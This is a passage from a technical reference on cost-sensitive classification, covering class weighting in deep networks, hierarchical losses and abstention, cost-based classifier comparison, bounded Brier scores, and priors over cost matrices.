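Zhou and Liu's method instead checks whether suitable weights exist and uses them if they do. Otherwise, it trains a separate classifier for every pair of classes, each with its own weights, and lets the classifiers vote. A thousand classes would require 499,500 classifiers. Zhou and Liu tested the traditional weights and the new method with C4.5 on 20 datasets, using random costs between 1 and 10. When suitable weights existed, the traditional weights significantly reduced the total cost on 8 datasets compared with ignoring costs, and the new method did so on 15. When no suitable weights existed, the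 traditional weights did so on 7 datasets and the new method on 17. On one very unbalanced dataset, the new method raised the cost by 23 percent.

Class weights can fail to represent a cost matrix even when it passes Zhou and Liu's test, because a class weight sets one penalty for missing the true class, whichever wrong label the classifier gives. For example, a classifier might have three classes, two breeds of terrier and a container ship, where confusing the terriers costs 1 and confusing either with the ship costs 100. These costs are the same in both directions, so every ratio is 1 and the test gives equal weights. If the classifier gives each terrier a probability of 0.3 and the ship 0.4, then with equal weights it predicts "ship", at an expected cost of 60. Predicting either terrier would have an expected cost of only 40.3. ImageNet's hierarchical costs are also the same in both directions,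 so the test would give equal weights for them too, and training would ignore the hierarchy.

### Why weights can fade in deep networks

Weights have an obvious effect on a simple model, which cannot fit all of its training data, because they influence which examples it gets wrong. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, so it does not have to misclassify examples of one class to get another right.

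Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After enough epochs, the result for most weights was indistinguishable from that of unweighted training.

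The networks' predictions for individual pictures also converged. For each of the 17 weightings, a majority vote of nine training runs decided the label of each test picture. On average, 82 percent of the weightings gave a picture the same label. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starting points, the average was 78 percent. With two classes, this measure cannot fall below 50 percent, and the two figures are not strictly comparable because voting removes some of the randomness from the first. Still, the weighting had surprisingly little lasting effect, given that it varied by a factor of 65,536.

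The effect of the weights also faded when the researchers trained a residual network, a common type of deep image network, without batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. With batch normalization, some of the effect remained after 1,000 epochs. L2 regularization, a penalty on large network parameters, also preserved part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 result awkward because it means the influence of a class weight depends on an unrelated setting. A developer who wants misses to count 99 times as much has no principled way to choose the penalty that achieves this.

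Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. Let z be the margin by which the correct class outscores the other on a training example. Once the model has the example right, the usual cross-entropy loss (the log loss of the previous section) is close to e^(−z). Training can always reduce this loss by making the parameters larger, so z keeps growing. A weight of 99 multiplies the loss by 99, or e^4.6, which has the same effect as reducing z by 4.6. A reduction of that size matters when z is 2 but hardly matters when z is 500.

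Xu and colleagues prove that when a straight boundary can separate the data, training a linear model leads toward the boundary with the widest margin, and the weights affect only how quickly it gets there. If the classes overlap, the weights do shift the final boundary. They also prove a similar result about the size of the margin for neural networks that separate their training data, under conditions that include very weak regularization.

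Training may approach this limit slowly, however. In the linear case, the bound on the remaining gap shrinks with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. Byrd and Lipton saw something similar when they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Developers typically fine-tune BERT (continue training it on their own task) for three or four epochs, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Weights may therefore work well in an ordinary short run, but how strongly they affect the model depends on when the developer stops training.

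### A loss that keeps the weights

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) argue that weights lose their effect because of the loss's exponential tail, the e^(−z) above, and not because of the network's size. They replace it with a tail that falls more slowly, such as 1/z. A weight of 99 then has the same effect as dividing z by 99, which matters however large z becomes.

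They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with ten times as many cats as dogs in training and equal numbers in the test. They also used a set of celebrity photographs, labeled by hair color, in which the smallest of four groups had only 33 training pictures. They trained every network until it classified all the training examples correctly. Weights made little difference with cross-entropy but consistently helped with the new loss, which beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9 percent in test accuracy. Stopping training early improved the weighted versions of both losses. On the cats and dogs, another modified loss did 2 percent better than theirs after a more thorough search for its settings.

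This answers the claim that weights cannot work in large networks, but the weights are still hard to choose. In the simplified linear problem that Wang and colleagues analyze, correcting an imbalance of τ to 1 takes a weight of about τ³, which is nearly a million when the imbalance is 99 to 1. Their experiments also corrected for unequal class sizes and did not use a cost matrix. Elkan's theorem connects unequal class sizes to unequal costs in principle, but it would give a weight of 99 for a 99 to 1 imbalance.

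Deleting examples changes a network's predictions more reliably than weighting them does. Byrd and Lipton found that removing pictures of one class changed their network's predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary cross-entropy on a balanced, reduced training set was a strong competitor. The widest-margin boundary depends on where the training examples are. Weighting leaves every example in place, but deletion can remove the ones that determine the boundary.

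Long training can also make the decision rule less reliable by making the network's probabilities less accurate. Byrd and Lipton note that after a network has fitted all its training data, its log loss on new data can rise even while its error rate falls. A developer who plans to use a threshold of 0.01 should therefore calibrate the probabilities on data the network has not trained on, or stop training earlier.

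### Recent tests with language models

Developers who turn language models into classifiers now often use weights and thresholds together. *Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) describes models that detect kinds of divisive language. The researchers weighted positive examples by the ratio of negatives to positives, up to 48 for the rarest label, then searched for the best threshold for each label. The tuned thresholds raised macro F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts each class equally, by 0.87 to 5.98 points over a threshold of 0.5. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026) also uses a weighted loss and searches for thresholds in steps as small as 0.01.

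These gains show that the choice of threshold still mattered even with a weighted loss. They don't prove that the effect of the weights had faded, because the best threshold for F1 may not be 0.5 even if the weights work perfectly.

Two other projects adjusted a fine-tuned model's decisions after training. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each language to recognize when tweets reclaim a slur, such as 0.42 for Italian, where the model tended to be less confident. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), a language model gave yes-or-no probabilities for two statements per question and accepted the second too often. The researchers gave the two statements different thresholds and made the threshold for the first depend on the decision about the second.

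None of the four set its thresholds from a stated cost. They are good evidence that 0.5 is a poor default for fine-tuned language models, but they don't show how well such a model would perform with a threshold of 0.01 based on real harms.

### When training has to change

The decision rule is sufficient when a model can separate the inputs that matter and its probabilities are accurate near the threshold. Wang and colleagues, citing Shimodaira, note that if a model can represent the true probabilities, unweighted training is best given enough data. A model with limited capacity can't learn every distinction, and the costs can change which ones it should learn.

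Suppose a very simple classifier can apply only one yes-or-no test to each input. There are 100 positives and 9,900 negatives. A miss costs 99 and a false alarm costs 1. The figures below are this reference's own.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs answered "yes" | 50 positives, 10 negatives | 95 positives, 905 negatives |
| Inputs answered "no" | 50 positives, 9,890 negatives | 5 positives, 8,995 negatives |
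| Fewest possible mistakes | 60 | 100 |
| Log loss | 0.0342 | 0.0356 |
| Lowest possible cost | 4,960 | 1,400 |

Training for accuracy or log loss would select question A. The resulting probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could reduce the cost below 4,960, because half of the positives are mixed in with 9,890 negatives. Training with positives weighted by 99 would select question B and cut the cost by more than two-thirds. A larger model could use both questions, and the costs could then be applied at the decision instead of in training.

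*A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) shows the same kind of tradeoff in a small model that sorts drug compounds into three categories of liver injury. Giving the rarest category more weight left overall accuracy unchanged at 0.70, but the model classified many more of the rare compounds correctly and more of the most common category incorrectly.

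Limited capacity is also common in systems built on large networks, because developers often keep the network fixed and train only its last layer for a new task. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose loss weights for this case, where the layer has too few parameters to fit all the data. A developer can test whether the weights help by training with and without them, calibrating both models on new data, and comparing their total costs under the same decision rule.

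Weights and thresholds cannot make up for having too few examples of a class, which Ling and Sheng treat as a separate problem from imbalance. If the training set has only three pictures of a dangerous mushroom species, weighting each by 99 still gives the classifier only three pictures to learn from.

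## Class hierarchies as a substitute for costs

Weights, modified losses and the expected-cost rule all require costs, and a developer can use a tree of classes to fill in the whole cost matrix. Each entry C(k, j) is the hierarchical distance between classes k and j, which is the height of the lowest node that contains both. Researchers have used these distances to train classifiers and to choose answers since the early ImageNet contests. The substitution makes sense only if confusing distant classes does more harm than confusing close ones.

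### What a tree puts in the matrix

A node's height is the length of the longest path from it down to a class. In the WordNet tree that Deng and colleagues used, the lowest node above both a sailboat and any kind of aircraft has height 6, so labeling a sailboat as an aircraft costs 6. Labeling it as a galleon costs less. The scale is roughly logarithmic, because moving up one level can more than double the number of classes under a node.

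A tree needs very little information to fill a large cost matrix. The tree in the main experiments below has 608 ImageNet classes and a height of 13. By this reference's count, its matrix has 369,056 entries for mistakes, which take at most 13 different values.

Although WordNet describes language, its distances are a fair guide to which classes classifiers confuse. Deng and colleagues found that their methods were more than three times as accurate on 200 randomly chosen classes as on 134 kinds of fungus, which lie close together in the tree. One exception is tuna, which appears under both "food" and "fish", two distant parts of the tree.

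A tree also restricts which costs are possible. Among any three classes, two join first and the third joins them both at the same node, so the two largest of the three distances are always equal. The previous section's example of a person, a gorilla and a statue had costs of 1,000, 10 and 1. No tree can produce those costs, even if the developer ignores the direction of each mistake.

### Training with the tree

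In the years after ImageNet dropped its hierarchical score, networks made far fewer mistakes, but the wrong answers were typically about as far from the true class in the class tree as before. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) pointed this out and proposed two ways to include the tree in the training loss.

One is hierarchical cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy is −log p for the true class, and that probability is a product of steps down the tree. For example, p(Norfolk terrier) = p(animal) × p(dog | animal) × p(Norfolk terrier | dog). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the new loss gives each step its own weight:

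hierarchical cross-entropy = −Σₙ e^(−α·depth(n)) log p(n | parent of n)

The sum runs over the nodes from the true class up to the one just below the root, and depth(n) is the number of steps from the root to n. If α is 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger α makes lower nodes count for less. Suppose α is 0.5 and a network gives the true class, terrier, a probability of 0.5. By this reference's calculation, the loss is 0.15 if the remaining probability goes to another breed of dog and 0.42 if it goes to a container ship. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.69 in both cases.

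The other method, soft labels, changes the target that the network learns to match. Instead of a target of 1 for the true class C and 0 for the rest, each class A gets

target(A) = e^(−β·d(A, C)) / Σ_B e^(−β·d(B, C))

where d is the hierarchical distance divided by the height of the tree. A large β puts nearly all of the target on the true class, and a small β spreads it over the neighbors.

Bertinetto and colleagues tested both, using a ResNet-18 throughout, on the 608 ImageNet classes and on 1,010 species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with a biological taxonomy. The table gives part of their results. "Per mistake" is the average distance over misclassified photographs. "Per image" is the average over all photographs, counting correct answers as 0.

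| Loss | ImageNet error | Per mistake | Per image | iNaturalist error | Per mistake | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 | 44.04% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Hierarchical, weaker (α = 0.2 and 0.1) | 32.31% | 6.87 | 2.22 | 44.01% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| Hierarchical, stronger (α = 0.5) | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 | 52.06% | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| Soft labels, stronger (β = 5 and 10) | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 | 55.54% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

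On ImageNet, the stronger hierarchical loss cut the distance per mistake by about 6 percent but produced 18 percent more mistakes. If the distances are costs, the loss should be judged by the average distance per image, which rose. The strongest evidence for the method comes from the weaker setting on iNaturalist, which slightly reduced the distance per image without adding errors.

The researchers also retrained the networks on trees with randomly shuffled nodes. The hierarchical distances, now measured on the random tree, were much worse, but at several settings the top-1 error was lower than with the real tree. They suggest this may be because a realistic tree stops the network from relying on brittle shortcuts. They conclude that a developer may want to impose application-specific relationships, but that the data may limit how well this works. This limit is a problem for anyone who hopes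 to train on a tree based on harms, since harmful confusions often involve classes that look alike.

Wu, Tygert and LeCun had little success with an earlier attempt, *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically* (2017). They wanted a system that recommends places to treat a Vietnamese restaurant as a smaller error than a park when someone asks for a Thai restaurant. In their experiments on text, training directly on a hierarchical loss often reduced that loss little more than training on ordinary cross-entropy did. They suggest that the hierarchical loss may be mainly useful for scoring classifiers.

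### How extra mistakes can improve the average

In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) objected to the "per mistake" average because a classifier can lower it by keeping all its bad mistakes and adding some mild ones.

The published figures fit that description. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, cross-entropy would make 3,158 mistakes with a total distance of about 22,000, and the stronger hierarchical loss would make 3,724 with a total of about 24,500. By this reference's arithmetic, the second network would reach those totals if it repeated every mistake of the first and added 566 more with an average distance of 4.4. The totals can't prove that it did, so Karthik and colleagues counted the mistakes at each distance. As β fell for soft labels on iNaturalist, the number of distant mistakes stayed about the same and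 the number of close ones grew. They found a similar pattern for the hierarchical loss and concluded that these methods largely add mild mistakes.

They also retrained the networks with a different way of cropping the photographs, which made every network more accurate. The small gain on iNaturalist disappeared for soft labels at β = 30, their weakest setting in the original tests. The distance per image was 0.96 with cross-entropy and 0.98 with soft labels.

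Calibration also worsened, most of all with soft labels. On the ImageNet classes, the expected calibration error was 1.6 percent for cross-entropy and 59 percent for soft labels at β = 5. Temperature scaling reduced the soft-label error only to 10.9 percent. The formula for the targets probably explains much of this. With 608 classes and β = 5, the target for the true class can never exceed 0.197 by this report's calculation, so a network that matched its targets perfectly would have less than 20 percent confidence in every answer. The hierarchical loss harmed calibration much less. At α = 0.5 its calibration error was 2.6 percent after temperature scaling, and at α = 0.4 on iNaturalist it was slightly better calibrated than cross-entropy.

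Karthik and colleagues recommend training a network in the ordinary way, then applying the expected-cost rule to its probabilities, with hierarchical distances as the costs. Deng and colleagues had done the same with older classifiers in 2010. Applied to the network, the rule slightly reduced the distance per image, with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped much more with ranking the alternatives, where its top 5 and top 20 classes were much closer to the truth than those of any of the specially trained networks. Better ranking helps a search engine or a person choosing from a list, but it matters less to an app that posts one label.

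Applying the costs when making the decision also makes it easier to change the tree. When the researchers shuffled the classes, the expected-cost rule still produced rankings that fitted the new tree, and its top-1 accuracy barely changed. Networks trained on the shuffled tree had to fit their features to it and did worse.

### Why a tree cannot overrule a likely class

The top answer barely changed because, as Karthik and colleagues proved, the expected-cost rule with hierarchical distances always chooses a class with a probability above 0.5, whatever the tree.

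Let i be the likely class and j any other class. Their lowest common ancestor in the hierarchy has height h, and P is the total probability of the classes under it. R(i) and R(j) are the expected costs of answering i and j.

1. A class outside the node is equally far from i and j, because both meet it at the same higher node. Such classes add the same amount to R(i) and R(j).
2. Inside the node, answering j costs h whenever i is true, so these classes add at least h·p(i) to R(j).
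3. No two classes inside the node are more than h apart, so they add at most h·(P − p(i)) to R(i).

Subtracting gives R(j) − R(i) ≥ h·(2p(i) − P). Since P is at most 1, the difference is positive whenever p(i) is above 0.5, so i has a lower expected cost than j.

Learning the branch lengths, which Karthik and colleagues suggest as a next step, would not change this result, because it holds for any costs that behave like distances. Suppose that C(i, j) = C(j, i) and C(i, k) ≤ C(i, j) + C(j, k). Then R(j) − R(i) ≥ C(i, j)·(2p(i) − 1), which is again positive when p(i) is above 0.5.

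A tree assigns the same cost to labeling a person as a gorilla as to labeling a gorilla as a person. So in the example with a 0.97 probability of a gorilla and 0.03 of a person, every tree leaves the more probable class, "gorilla", as the best label. The earlier cost matrix reversed the decision because it made labeling a person as a gorilla a thousand times as costly as the opposite mistake.

An option to abstain helps only if the tree puts the two classes far apart, but a biological taxonomy puts people and gorillas in the same family. In a tree of species, genera and families, they meet at height 2. The label "gorilla" then has an expected cost of 0.03 × 2 = 0.06, which is less than the 0.2 cost of abstaining used before, so the classifier applies it. The same tree assigns a higher cost to labeling a dog as a gorilla than to labeling a person as one, because dogs and gorillas meet only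 at the level of mammals.

A developer could put people on a separate branch that joins the rest of the tree only at the root. In a tree of height 13, "gorilla" would then have an expected cost of 0.39 and the classifier would abstain. But it would still apply the label once the probability of a person fell below about 1.5 percent, whereas with a cost of 1,000 that probability would have to be below one in 5,000. Stretching the branch to a length of 1,000 would lower the threshold to that level, but labeling a gorilla, a statue or a coat on a hook as a person would then also cost 1,000, and the app would stop naming people whenever there was the slightest doubt.

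*Bayes-optimal Hierarchical Classification over Asymmetric Tree-Distance Loss* (2018) makes the costs in a tree depend on direction by giving each branch one cost for moving up and another for moving down. Labeling a person as a gorilla then costs the way up from "person" plus the way down to "gorilla". But other mistakes use the same branches, so directed branches, like class weights, cannot single out one pair of classes. In a tree where statues are further from people than gorillas are, and chimpanzees and people meet gorillas at the same node, two smaller costs limit this one. If labeling a person as a statue should cost 10, the way up can cost at most 10, and if labeling a chimpanzee as a gorilla should cost 1, the way down can cost at most 1. Labeling a person as a gorilla can then cost at most 11, although it should cost 1,000.

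### Answering at a coarser level

A classifier can also use a tree to abstain partially, whether or not distances in the tree match the harm of errors. If it can't tell two dog breeds apart, it can answer "dog" and withhold only the breed. Answering with the root, which covers every class, is full abstention.

The probability of a node is the sum of the probabilities of the classes under it. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) works out the best answer for a range of scoring rules. If the cost is the number of branches between the answer and the true class, the best answer is the deepest node with a probability above 0.5, a result the paper credits to Ramaswamy and colleagues. Starting from the root, each move down to a child brings the answer one branch closer to the true class if that class is under the child, and one branch further away otherwise. The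 move is therefore worthwhile when the child's probability is above 0.5, and at most one child can qualify at each step.

With separate costs for the two directions, the threshold for moving down to a node becomes

cost of a wrong step down / (cost of a wrong step down + cost of stopping one step too early)

This has the same form as Elkan's threshold for two classes. If a wrong step costs 99 and an unnecessarily vague answer costs 1, the classifier should name a breed only when it is at least 99 percent sure.

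Plaud and colleagues also found that the choice of rule matters most when the class is very uncertain, as with blurred photographs. On a clear photograph, where one class has nearly all the probability, most rules give the same answer.

In 2012, Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, approached the problem from the other side. A developer states a required accuracy, and an algorithm called DARTS looks for the most informative answers that achieve it. An answer counts as correct if it is the true class or any node above it. The reward for a correct answer is the information it gives, log₂ of the total number of classes divided by the number under the chosen node. With 1,000 classes, naming one exactly is worth about 10 bits, and naming a group of 125 is worth 3. DARTS picks the node with the highest value of

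(reward + λ) × probability

and searches for the λ that gives the required accuracy on a validation set. Suppose a breed has a probability of 0.4 and "dog", with 125 breeds under it, has 0.98. If λ is 0, the values are about 4.0 and 2.9, so the answer is the breed. If λ is 10, they are 8.0 and 12.7, and the answer is "dog".

According to the paper, the best exact accuracy on ten thousand categories at the time was 16.7 percent. Deng (2012) reported in a thesis that, with coarser answers allowed, the algorithm could guarantee 90 percent accuracy on ten thousand categories and still give an informative answer 83 percent of the time.

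Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, use a simpler rule called Climbing. It calibrates the probabilities by temperature scaling, starts at the most probable class and moves up the hierarchy until it reaches a node whose probability meets a threshold. In their example, a classifier reads a brain scan and gives each of three types of malignant tumor a probability of 0.33. An ordinary classifier with a threshold above 0.33 would abstain, and a doctor would learn nothing, while Climbing would answer "malignant" with 99 percent confidence. Raising the threshold can never turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because every node above a correct answer is also correct.

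The rule was tested on 1,115 ImageNet models. To allow comparison with all-or-nothing abstention, coverage was extended to partial answers, with an exact class counting as 1, the root as 0 and a group of classes as a value in between. Averaged over all levels of coverage, Climbing reduced the error measure by about 15 percent for the ImageNet models and by 24 percent for six models trained on iNaturalist. In one large model, the error rate fell from 13 percent to 4 percent when the threshold reduced coverage to 0.8.

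Goren and colleagues also propose a method for setting the threshold to reach a required accuracy, and in their tests it used 5,000 labeled examples. The method came closer to the target accuracy than DARTS did and usually kept more coverage at high targets.

| Required accuracy | Coverage with DARTS | Coverage with Goren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
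| 99% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The table also shows how much information a classifier loses when we try to prevent a rare disaster by demanding higher overall accuracy. Raising the required accuracy from 95 to 99 percent removes nearly half of the remaining information, and the 1 percent of errors still allowed can be of any kind. A classifier that is 97 percent sure of the label "gorilla" would still output it at any threshold up to 0.97.

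Even when the classifier does choose a coarser label, that label has to be harmless. In a biological taxonomy, "gorilla" belongs to the family that contains the great apes and people. If Google's app had labeled Alciné's photograph "great ape" or "animal", these scoring rules would have counted the answer as correct, but the insult would have been much the same. By contrast, "malignant" is a useful coarse answer because a doctor knows what to do next. Plaud and colleagues similarly say that when cancers are hard to tell apart, the general diagnosis may be the best answer if one treatment works for several types.

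### Trees designed for a particular use

Developers can design their own tree instead of taking one from a dictionary or from biology. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* lets testers set the weight of each branch, and its example shows that the same classes can need different trees. In work on DNA, labeling a house cat as a dog may be worse than labeling it as a jaguar. For a trail camera that alerts animal control, the opposite is probably true. Two of the paper's scores depend on the direction of the error, but only when one label is higher in the tree than the other. They are symmetric between two classes at the bottom, so they would also penalize both of the gorilla mistakes equally.

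Some medical trees follow clinical importance more closely. Every type of bone-marrow cell belongs to a lineage, and many types are stages through which a healthy cell matures. *HemaHier* (Bozorgpour, Schüffler and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree from both facts. Distances in the tree assign a low cost to mistaking a cell for a neighboring stage and the highest cost to mistaking it for a cell of another lineage. The classifier first estimates the lineage, then divides that lineage's probability among its cell types. *HemaHier* uses the distances only to score the result.

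On the largest of three datasets, with 171,374 cells, the share of cells assigned to the wrong lineage fell from 12.7 percent with an ordinary classifier to 10.6 percent. Accuracy also rose, from 81.5 to 84.2 percent, so the improvement did not come from making more mild mistakes. The researchers describe the remaining errors as fewer and milder, but the evidence that they are fewer is stronger. By this reference's calculation, wrong-lineage errors fell only from 69 to 67 percent of all mistakes. When the researchers also adapted the underlying network to the task, the two classifiers were closer, at 8.8 and 8.4 percent.

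*H2EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026) provides better evidence that a tree can change the kind of mistake a classifier makes. Its network makes a separate decision at each branching point, estimates how much evidence it has for that decision, and multiplies the probabilities along the path. Liu and Zhuang tested it on 100 aircraft variants and on 40 types of skin lesion arranged in a four-level diagnostic tree. Its accuracy on the exact classes was statistically tied with an ordinary network's, which rules out Karthik and colleagues' objection. When it misclassified an aircraft, it still named the right manufacturer 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 38.9 percent for the ordinary network. Unlike soft labels, it also improved calibration, reducing the calibration error on skin lesions from 31.4 to 16.4 percent.

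In the skin results, only 30 percent of the new network's mistakes stayed within the right category at the second level of the tree. When the researchers supplied the correct top-level category, accuracy on the 40 types rose from about 57 to about 79 percent, so many of the errors began at the first decision. Liu and Zhuang motivate the work by contrasting two errors, mistaking one kind of mole for another and calling a melanoma benign. But their severity measures record how far down the tree a mistake begins and whether it stays in the right category, so they do not distinguish a missed melanoma from a false alarm.

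## Choosing when the costs are uncertain

A hospital may know only a range for how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm. That range is often enough to choose between two classifiers. It is harder to use for classifying a single photograph, because the right decision depends on whether anyone can find out more about the costs first.

### Comparing classifiers over a range of costs

Suppose that three classifiers examine the same 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are positive. The figures are this reference's own.

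| Classifier | Positives found | Positives missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 18 | 94.2% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 198 | 79.2% |
| C | 70 | 30 | 108 | 86.2% |

If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed positive costs m, A's total cost is 18 + 40m and B's is 198 + 10m. The two are equal when m is 6. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, A has the lower total cost, at 98 against 218. If it costs 20 times as much, B has the lower total cost, at 398 against 818.

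An ROC graph shows this tradeoff without costs. The vertical axis is the share of positives that a classifier finds, and the horizontal axis is the share of negatives that it wrongly labels positive. A is the point (0.02, 0.60) and B is the point (0.22, 0.90). A classifier that outputs probabilities traces an ROC curve as its decision threshold changes.

Costs enter the graph as straight lines. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that two classifiers have the same expected cost if the line joining them has a slope of

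(C(1,0) × proportion of negatives) / (C(0,1) × proportion of positives)

In the example above, the slope is 9/m. Setting this equal to 1.5, the slope of the line from A to B, again gives m = 6. In Provost and Fawcett's example, negatives outnumber positives by five to one, so the slope is 5 if both errors cost the same and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. The steeper the line, the more it favors classifiers with few false alarms over those that find more of the positives.

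A developer can rule out some classifiers before settling the costs. A string stretched over the top of the points, from the bottom left corner of the graph (never raising an alarm) to the top right corner (always raising one), would follow the upper edge of their convex hull. A classifier can be the best choice for some costs only if it touches this string. C lies below it, so for every value of m, either A or B has a lower cost, even though C finds more positives than A and raises fewer false alarms than B. Tossing a coin for each input to choose between A and B would also beat C, finding 75 positives on average with the same 108 false alarms.

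A is best when m is between 0.3 and 6, and B is best when m is between 6 and about 70. Below 0.3 it is best never to raise an alarm, and above 70 always to raise one. So a developer who can say only that a miss costs between 10 and 50 times as much as a false alarm knows enough to choose B. If the range includes 6, Provost and Fawcett advise keeping both classifiers and choosing between them when the system is in use.

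A cost curve displays the same information by plotting expected cost against the relative cost of the two errors (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012, *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*). If a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, as in the earlier discussion of log loss, each classifier with a fixed threshold is a straight line. A's average cost per input is 0.018c + 0.040(1 − c), and B's is 0.198c + 0.010(1 − c). The lines cross at c = 1/7, which is equivalent to m = 6. The vertical gap between them is the extra average cost of choosing the wrong classifier, which is hard to read from an ROC graph.

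Decision curve analysis, a method from medical informatics, measures benefit instead. For a decision threshold τ and N patients,

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × τ / (1 − τ)

A doctor who treats anyone with at least a 5 percent risk accepts up to 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false alarm counts as 1/19 of a true positive. At that threshold, B has a net benefit of 0.080 and A has 0.059. B is therefore worth as much as a test that finds 80 positives per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. At a threshold of 25 percent, A has a net benefit of 0.054 and B has 0.024. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit is a rescaled version of expected cost, so at any one threshold, decision curves and cost curves rank classifiers in the same order.

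All three graphs are least reliable where one error is far worse than the other. If a miss costs 50, B's ten misses account for 500 of its total cost of 698. Three more misses, which could easily happen by chance, would raise the total to 848. The graphs are also limited to two classes. A problem with 1,000 classes has 999,000 costs, too many to give each its own axis.

### The Brier score as an average over costs

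A developer comparing many models may want a single number for each, such as the Brier score. A short calculation shows why this score weights all cost ratios equally.

Suppose that a classifier gives an input a probability s of being positive, and that the user sets the decision threshold equal to c. This is the best threshold if the probabilities are calibrated. The user then predicts "positive" whenever c is no more than s. If the input is really negative, the result is a false alarm costing c for every c from 0 to s. The average cost over all values of c from 0 to 1 is

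∫₀ˢ c dc = s²/2

If the input is really positive, the user misses it whenever c is above s, and the average cost is (1 − s)²/2. Both results are half the squared gap between the probability and the truth. The Brier score averages the full squared gap, so it is twice the average cost over all cost ratios. Flores and colleagues' formula leaves out this factor of two. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid it by scaling the two costs to add up to 2 on average. The factor does not affect which classifier scores better.

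The calculation depends on how the user sets the threshold. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with a naive Bayes model and a decision tree tested on the same data. The table shows the average cost over all cost ratios for three ways of setting the threshold.

| Threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost ratio (the Brier score) | 0.328 | 0.231 |
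| Set so that the share of inputs labeled positive equals a miss's share of the two costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The decision tree has the better Brier score, but the naive Bayes model achieves the lowest cost overall with the third method. That method uses only the ranking of inputs, and naive Bayes ranks them better, with an AUC-ROC of 0.791 against the tree's 0.671. A model with a poor Brier score may therefore need recalibrating rather than discarding.

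Flores and colleagues cite a critique by Assel and colleagues, who objected that the Brier score averages over cost ratios that no doctor would consider plausible. The bounded-threshold version answers this by averaging only over values of c between two limits, a and b:

1. Replace every probability below a with a, and every probability above b with b.
2. For each input, take the squared gap between the new probability and the truth. Subtract the smallest gap that the limits allow, which is a² for a negative and (1 − b)² for a positive.
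3. Average the results and divide by b − a. Halving this gives the average cost on the scale used above.

If b is 3 percent, predictions of 3 percent and 50 percent count the same, because the patient would get the treatment in both cases at every threshold in the range.

Flores and colleagues applied this to predictions of breast cancer. Doctors often recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to patients whose risk exceeds a threshold, but sources disagree about whether that threshold should be 1.66, 2 or 3 percent. The researchers compared two existing models with two of their own. One of theirs, trained with an internal threshold of 2 percent, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the best bounded score between 1.66 and 3 percent (0.000545, against 0.000662). A hospital that used the ordinary score would have rejected this model, even though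 its loss was about 18 percent lower for the decisions the hospital's doctors face. Moderate changes to the 1.66 and 3 percent limits did not affect the ranking.

When the plausible range is very wide, an evaluator also has to decide how to weight the costs within it. Suppose a miss is between 100 and 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The bounded Brier score gives equal weight to equal ranges of c, so by this reference's calculation, half of the weight falls on ratios between 100 and about 200. Flores and colleagues also propose a bounded log loss, which spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, so half of it falls on ratios above about 3,200. The log loss suits an evaluator who is worried about rare disasters better.

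### A prior over cost matrices

These scores help a developer choose a classifier, but the classifier still has to decide what to do with each photograph. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell describes the algorithm proposed for the gorilla case in more detail. The program starts with a prior over cost matrices, which gives a probability to each matrix that might be the right one. It uses this prior to decide which images are safe to label, when to say "don't know" and what to ask people.

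Russell specifies a "structured" prior, which is essential when there are a thousand classes. For example, the prior could use one unknown number for the cost of labeling a person as any kind of animal. If the classes included 400 animals, one answer about that cost would determine 400 entries in the cost matrix.

It may seem that uncertainty about costs would by itself make such a program careful. It does not, because expected cost is linear in the costs:

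average of Σⱼ C(k, j) p(j) over the matrices = Σⱼ [average of C(k, j)] p(j)

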